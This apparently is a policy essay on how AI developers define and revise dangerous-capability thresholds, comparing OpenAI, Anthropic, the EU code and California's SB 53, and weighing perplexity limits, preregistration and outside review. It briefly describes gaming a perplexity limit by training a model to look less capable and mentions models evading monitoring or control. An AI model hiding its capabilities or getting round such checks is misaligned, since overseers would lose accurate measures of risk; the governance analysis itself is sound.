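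OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is easy to defend under its own criteria, which require a tracked danger to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda tends to work slowly, and people can answer it. But OpenAI adopted those criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so they aren't independent evidence that the removal was right. Someone who thought slow political manipulation was among the worst things AI could do would dispute the criteria themselves.

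A new danger must meet the same criteria to get onto the list. OpenAI keeps a second list, of research categories, for abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet qualify. Its staff develop threat models and tests for them, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI also plans to review the framework at least once a year. This process is slowest for the dangers that people understand least, because an ability that nobody can measure stays on the research list and has no threshold. Long-range autonomy was still on the research list when it became the central issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

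The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes some of this choice away from developers. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI signed, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU only months after dropping persuasion from its own framework. A signatory with no cyber threshold of its own would also have to assess cyberattacks.

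Besides these four risks, signatories must list other ways their model could seriously harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents. They then decide which of these risks are systemic, which roughly means that they come from the most advanced abilities and could spread widely, and must analyse those as they do the four named ones. They must also reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and explain any changes to the EU's AI Office.

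This is the most demanding rule on unlisted dangers in any of these documents. Its weakness is that the developer does the searching. A company that fails to imagine a danger still complies if its search was reasonable, and a company that would prefer not to find one has some room to call a danger non-systemic. The AI Office can challenge the result, but it usually knows less about the model than the developer.

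### Learning or evasion?

Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another reason to ignore the crossing. He would like companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because a commitment does little if it holds only while the company agrees with it. People rushing to release a model are also good at finding reasons why this case is different.

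Developers answer that keeping a mistaken definition protects nobody. Anthropic's experience in 2024 supports them to some extent. Its rule requiring full evaluations every three months led teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. If it had kept the replication trigger, it might have spent effort on safeguards against the wrong threat. The company also found that "specific methodologies may become outdated" as research advanced, and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

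The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes loosen a rule, because otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening rules, especially when a particular model is about to trigger one, and he wants companies to make some real sacrifices even when a rule now looks silly to them. The two sides mostly disagree about how an outsider could tell whether a company loosened a rule because it had learned something.

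It would help to check whether the developer changed the rule before it knew the result, whether the change loosened or tightened the rule, and whether someone outside the company approved it.

| Change | What the developer knew | Effect on the rule | Outside approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic makes replication a checkpoint, October 2024 | No model had reached a harmful threshold, by its own account | Looser, but it added a threshold for AI research | None announced |
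| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, April 2025 | It had rated models "Medium", never "High" | Looser | None announced |
| Anthropic rewords the novel-weapons threshold, May 2026 | It had biology results from Mythos Preview, but had announced no crossing | Narrower | None announced |

The replication change looks most like learning, because no model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic explained its mistake, and it added a stricter rule where it now saw more danger. OpenAI also removed persuasion before any model reached a level that would have restricted its release, but didn't add another threshold in its place. The novel-weapons change is the hardest to judge. The reason for it is plausible, but Anthropic already had results from a much stronger model and doesn't explain in its changelog which kinds of help the new wording excludes.

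The strongest objection to Anthropic's July 2026 change to its AI research threshold is the timing, because the company's own estimate of the speed-up was then just below the required doubling. The change spared the company little, since it announced in November that it had crossed the threshold anyway.

With Mythos Preview there was no rule to change, and Anthropic was stricter than its policy required. Mowshowitz also predicted that developers would act on an obvious danger even if no threshold technically covered it. That is to their credit, but it depends on who is in charge at the time, and written thresholds were supposed to make that less important.

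None of the checks is decisive alone. A company that tests its models throughout training nearly always has some idea of the next result, so a rule change made before the official result may still anticipate it. Tightening a rule doesn't constrain the company if no model is close to triggering it, and loosening one can be correct. Outside approval is the best of the three checks because it doesn't require judging the company's motives, but it is missing from every row.

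Anthropic's rules come fairly close to providing independent review of changes to its definitions. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Outside reviewers may examine the reasoning in a Risk Report, and another outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Neither is responsible for deciding whether a new definition is better than the old one. Anthropic could require the Trust's approval for any change that loosens a threshold, as it already does for Risk Reports that rely heavily on what competitors are doing.

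An easier step would be for the developer to report the next model's result under both the old wording and the new. If the results agree, the change made no difference for that model, and readers have little reason to be suspicious. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers know exactly what the revision permitted, and the developer has to defend the revision as it applies to a real model.

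## Should a criterion be a number, a description or an argument?

People who draft laws face a similar choice. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, while "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the two differ in when somebody works out what the law requires. Legislators do that work for a rule before anyone drives, while a court does most of it for a standard afterwards, when it decides whether 50 miles per hour on an icy road was excessive.

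A rule takes more effort to write, because its authors have to think through cases that may never come up. A standard takes more effort each time someone applies it, and people who want to obey it have to guess what a court will decide. A rule is therefore usually the better investment when the same kind of case comes up often:

a rule is cheaper if: number of uses × effort saved per use > extra effort of writing it

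Suppose experts need 200 days to write a precise capability criterion and 5 days to apply it to each model, while a vague one takes 20 days to write and 35 to apply. The precise criterion takes 180 more days to write but saves 30 days per model, so it makes up the extra time after six models. A company that assesses only four models before the tests go out of date would save time with the vague one. If twelve companies shared the precise criterion and each assessed four models, they would use it 48 times, far more than the six needed to justify writing it.

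This arithmetic is based on a judge who has no stake in the answer. But an AI developer usually judges its own model, often in the few weeks before a release, and may lose a great deal if it finds the model dangerous. Time pressure and self-interest are reasons to settle as much as possible beforehand, even though a threshold that comes up rarely, in a field nobody understands well, is otherwise a good candidate for a standard.

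A criterion can contain a number and still be a standard in Kaplow's sense. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires double the progress it would expect without AI. The multiple is exact, but someone has to estimate after the fact how much progress there would have been without AI, and most of the disagreement is about that estimate.

Descriptions also suffer from what the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961), meaning that general words leave some cases unsettled. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that this happens because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. When such a case arises, somebody has to choose whether the rule applies.

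Both problems have affected AI thresholds. It is unclear whether OpenAI's phrase about automating cyber operations "end-to-end" covers a campaign in which AI does 80–90% of the work. Until July 2026, when its own estimate was close to the threshold, Anthropic had not decided whether AI that only offsets a slowdown in research should count as acceleration. Anthropic made that choice itself, whereas in the park example a court would decide.

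### A number for the model: the perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) presents the limits as a way to preserve human control while companies keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

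The suggested yardstick is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Testers then check how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

Log-perplexity is also called the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" about a week before Altman and Brockman did. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.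 He admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

That admission is also the best argument for the proposal. Unlike a description of a dangerous ability, a limit on perplexity doesn't depend on somebody having thought of the danger, so it could apply to a model whose most dangerous ability isn't on any company's list. It also gives early notice, because a developer can measure the loss before starting the later stages of training.

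Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. Loss depends only on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, including much of its ability to solve scientific problems and write code.

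oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, gives some of the figures. They compare the loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the capability index. That gap is about a year and a half of progress at the rate Anthropic's models improved before their recent acceleration, roughly 15 points a year. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through.

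OpenAI's own graph shows the same thing over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on it, although they were released almost three years apart. Pretraining has improved a lot since then, so the measure may be more informative about current models than about those of 2024. Mowshowitz still thinks it misses at least half the picture.

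In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov estimates how fast the capabilities of models that anyone can download rise when the perplexity of the underlying model stays the same. They rise 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same were true of Anthropic, whose recent pace was about 29 points a year, a freeze on perplexity would slow it to about 15 points a year, roughly its pace before the acceleration. Ivanov doubts whether the estimate carries over to the leading companies. Under a freeze, they would have a strong reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous direction.

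### Precise and still easy to game

Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000-word text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. One company splits the text into 1,300 tokens and reports a loss of 0.77 per token. The other splits it into 1,700 and reports 0.59. If the criterion were a loss below 0.68 per token, only the second model would meet it, even though the two are equally good.

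The companies could fix this by dividing the loss by the number of characters. They would also need to use the same test text, since each currently measures loss on its own code. If they published that text, models could be trained on it, so somebody would have to keep it secret.

A developer could also make a model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly. If one token in a hundred contained a Z and the model gave each of these a one-in-a-million chance, they would add about 0.14 to its average loss. A model that would otherwise score 0.66 would then score about 0.80 and appear well on the safe side of the limit.

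Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a perplexity limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it at least involves a concrete measurement. They think a simple freeze on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development. That judgement seems fair if the proposal is treated as one measure among several. However, Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

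Even if nobody cheated, a loss of 0.69 wouldn't correspond to any fixed level of harm. Nobody can tell from it whether a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares prediction loss to reaction time, which psychologists can measure exactly and which is weakly related to intelligence. Somebody who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever. Prediction loss can also be measured exactly, but it is only related to capability.

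Lewis argues that most AI measures can show which of two models is better but not by how much. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this single update would have added more capability than the whole earlier history of AI. On a logarithmic scale, it was an unremarkable gain of a little over one doubling.

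The criterion "no model that scores above 80 without extra protection" is safer to write in advance than "twice the usual rate of progress", because it needs only a scale that puts models in the right order. Measuring a rate of progress also requires each point on the scale to represent the same gain in capability.

### A number for the harm: California's SB 53

California took the opposite approach in its frontier AI law of 2025, Senate Bill 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading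 its developer's or user's control.

These figures make some harms easy to classify. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would clearly be large enough for the California law, but it would fall short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The figures also help a developer decide which scenarios to analyse. An ordinary phishing incident, for example, causes far less than $1 billion in damage.

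A tester can't measure whether a finished model is a "50-death model". The law sets no minimum probability, so each developer must decide when a risk is "material". It also sets no level of ability, but requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so two companies could comply with quite different ones. The term "expert-level assistance" is as open to interpretation as "meaningful uplift".

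Perplexity measures a model precisely and the California figures specify a harm precisely, but neither shows how the model relates to the harm. A developer that adopted both would still face most of the original difficulty, which is connecting them through a threat model, a proxy task and a judgement about what the score implies.

### From tests to arguments

Anthropic began in 2023 with a criterion that was close to a rule. A model would count as showing early signs of autonomous replication if it succeeded at half of the tasks on a published list. Anyone with the results could apply this criterion, including people who distrusted the company.

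When Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, it also began to rely more on written reasoning. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that the older policy required an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. This was a document explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Passing the tests was no longer enough, because the company also had to give reasons for thinking the model safe.

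In February 2026 Anthropic went further and recommended that every developer whose models reach certain thresholds give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to making the affirmative case, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

An argument can use evidence that a fixed test would miss, such as an unexpected result or a newly discovered weakness in the test itself. It can also cover a danger that the policy describes badly. But the conclusion it has to reach still contains the word "significantly". Unless the developer says how large an increase in risk would be significant, the vagueness moves from the threshold into the argument.

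### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 policy, set out the reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes bad decisions harder if it rests on correct predictions about the future, but gets in the way of good decisions if those predictions were wrong. People who have to carry out a rule they consider unreasonable also tend to follow its letter and neglect its purpose.

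Karnofsky's most interesting evidence is about how the old thresholds affected Anthropic's own judgement. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required protections that Karnofsky thinks nobody could have built in time, so it would have had to pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

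Later events that year fit this account. By the time Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, meeting the threshold no longer obliged it to stop. It might have been slower to announce this under the old policy. But this is only one case, and the coming share sale gave the company other reasons to disclose.

Karnofsky thinks specific requirements make sense where people understand the problem fairly well, as with the third-level protections against weapons misuse. He credits the old policy with getting Anthropic to build defences it otherwise wouldn't have built. For more advanced systems, he prefers a regime modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, in which a developer would have to address certain topics but could choose how to show that the risk was low.

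This agrees with Kaplow's reasoning, since it makes little sense to settle a rule's content before anyone knows enough to do it well. The comparison with drug approval gives less support to Anthropic's current practice, because although a drug company also makes its case in its own words, the agency decides whether that case is good enough.

### Who decides whether an argument is strong?

The critics' main complaint, made in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a close reading of the new policy, is that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. A company that badly wants to release a model can always write a case that convinces itself. Even readers who trust Anthropic may not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI with the same freedom.

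A fixed test lets an outsider catch a company breaking its own rule. An outsider who finds an argument weak can only say so, and the company can disagree. METR, for instance, found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, but the policy did not tie any decision to that finding.

Others object to the change itself. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, one reader writes that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that people should hold it to the thresholds. The reader therefore considers the rewrite a broken promise, even though the text had always allowed revisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for making the policy seem binding.

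The old rules were less binding than they looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. If Anthropic had wanted to use this clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little risk, even if that was untrue. So the earlier policy also relied on an argument that Anthropic would have judged itself, though only in an emergency.

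Williams and Freund, who both work at GovAI but give their own views, disliked the new policy at first and later came to see it more favorably. They would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't follow, and they value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They remain worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

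Karnofsky replies that outsiders can compare different companies' reports, and that companies will compete to produce better ones. He concedes that the policy doesn't force anyone to write a good report and that it depends on people inside the company who take it seriously. Relying on such people may be enough at Anthropic, but it is a weak safeguard at companies that lack them, which is where a criterion would be most useful.

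His own testimony also suggests a remedy he didn't choose. If staff felt great pressure to find that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic could relieve it by making the consequences of finding a model above the threshold less severe, as it did. It could also have given the decision to somebody who wouldn't face those consequences.

### An alarm first, then a judgement

Developers can use more than one form. They could use a number to decide when to look closely at a model and an argument to interpret what they find. The number would then only have to mark a point below which nobody needs to worry yet, rather than the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

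Using a number to trigger a full assessment guards against inattention, and against a developer putting off an awkward assessment. Perplexity is also better suited to this use than to setting a hard limit. If a model's loss fell below an agreed level, its developer would have to carry out a full assessment before the next stage of training, regardless of what the loss turned out to mean. A false alarm would take up some weeks of expert time but would not cancel the model.

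The main risk is that an alarm fails to go off. One based on perplexity would have missed o3, because its gains came after pretraining. According to oaoage, Kaplan's answer is to track overall capability, the ability to get around monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts likewise favoured different metrics for different purposes, and widely agreed that nobody should judge a model's risk by its training compute alone.

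Adding alarms catches more dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose each of two alarms misses 20% of dangerous models and goes off for 20% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent and either alarm is enough to start an assessment, together they miss 4% of the dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2) but go off for 36% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Two alarms based on similar benchmarks would tend to miss the same dangerous models, so adding the second would help less. A loss measurement and a test of whether a model can evade monitoring would be a better pair because they have less in common.

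### Plans registered in advance

In preregistration, a developer fixes the test and its analysis beforehand. This addresses a different failure, in which the developer sees the result and then picks a convenient interpretation.

The temptation to switch analyses is strong because a developer could clear a model without falsifying anything. Suppose a result puts a model over the threshold, but the developer could defend seven other analyses, each with a 20% chance of giving the opposite verdict. If these chances were independent, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of the seven cleared the model. The real figure would be lower because the analyses overlap.

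Registration also lets a company write its test plan a month before an assessment, using what people have learned since it set its thresholds, and still commit to the plan before seeing the result. If it writes a threshold three years ahead, it has to guess what models will be like. Anthropic would keep much of what it gained by no longer naming its tests in its policy if it named them shortly before each assessment.

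Registering a test plan in advance has moderate drawbacks. It could lock testers into a flawed test, and publishing the plan could reveal the questions to people who train models, so an outside party might have to keep it confidential. Because developers test models throughout training, testers also have to register the plan before informal results make the outcome obvious.

Registering a plan doesn't fix a badly chosen threshold. If a company registers a fivefold uplift as its criterion but people would already be in danger at twofold, it will miss dangerous models even if it follows the plan exactly.

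### Outside judges

Only an outside decision-maker directly addresses the conflict of interest. Under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic must obtain an independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields that matter for international security, which Williams and Freund call a very high bar. Anthropic itself decides whether the redactions are significant.

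Karnofsky says the requirement starts so late partly because reviewers would see highly sensitive information, and Anthropic could hardly dispute an unreasonable verdict in public without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find. Many of the people with the right knowledge know Anthropic's staff socially, and those staff could be major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviews. He expects government agencies to be reluctant to comment publicly on particular companies. He hopes to have regular reviews well before the policy requires them, and thinks the threshold for requiring them should ideally be lower.

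Anthropic has since announced a broader plan. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. This would considerably reduce the problem of secret evidence. But the evaluators wouldn't make the decisions, so the company could still interpret the same evidence differently and go ahead.

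An outside body with the power to decide could limit itself to disputed cases, which would keep the work manageable. It might have handled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the framework named nobody to choose between two readings of one table. If it had heard both sides and published its reasons, every company would have learned what "long-range autonomy" meant in that case. Courts make standards more definite in this way, one decision at a time. With so few threshold disputes, the process would be slow, though faster if several companies accepted the same body.

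The most obvious drawback would be delay, and a rival or campaign group could raise a dispute just to hold up a release. The body would need a deadline for its decision and a rule for how to treat the model until then. The cautious rule is to treat the model as over the threshold, which also gives the developer a reason to hand over its evidence quickly.

Another drawback, which Mowshowitz acknowledges is a fair objection, is that a government able to reject any safety argument could use that power to pressure a company for unrelated purposes. A private reviewer that a company pays or selects may instead be too lenient, in the hope of more work. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, which suggests using a panel with members from several organisations. Such a panel would be slower and harder to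 assemble, but no single party could easily control it.

Such a panel would be well placed to decide whether a test was fair or whether a model fits a description. If the framework also left it to decide how much extra risk of mass death is acceptable, the panel's decision would be harder to justify, because technical experts have no special authority on that question and a company can't give them any by appointing them.
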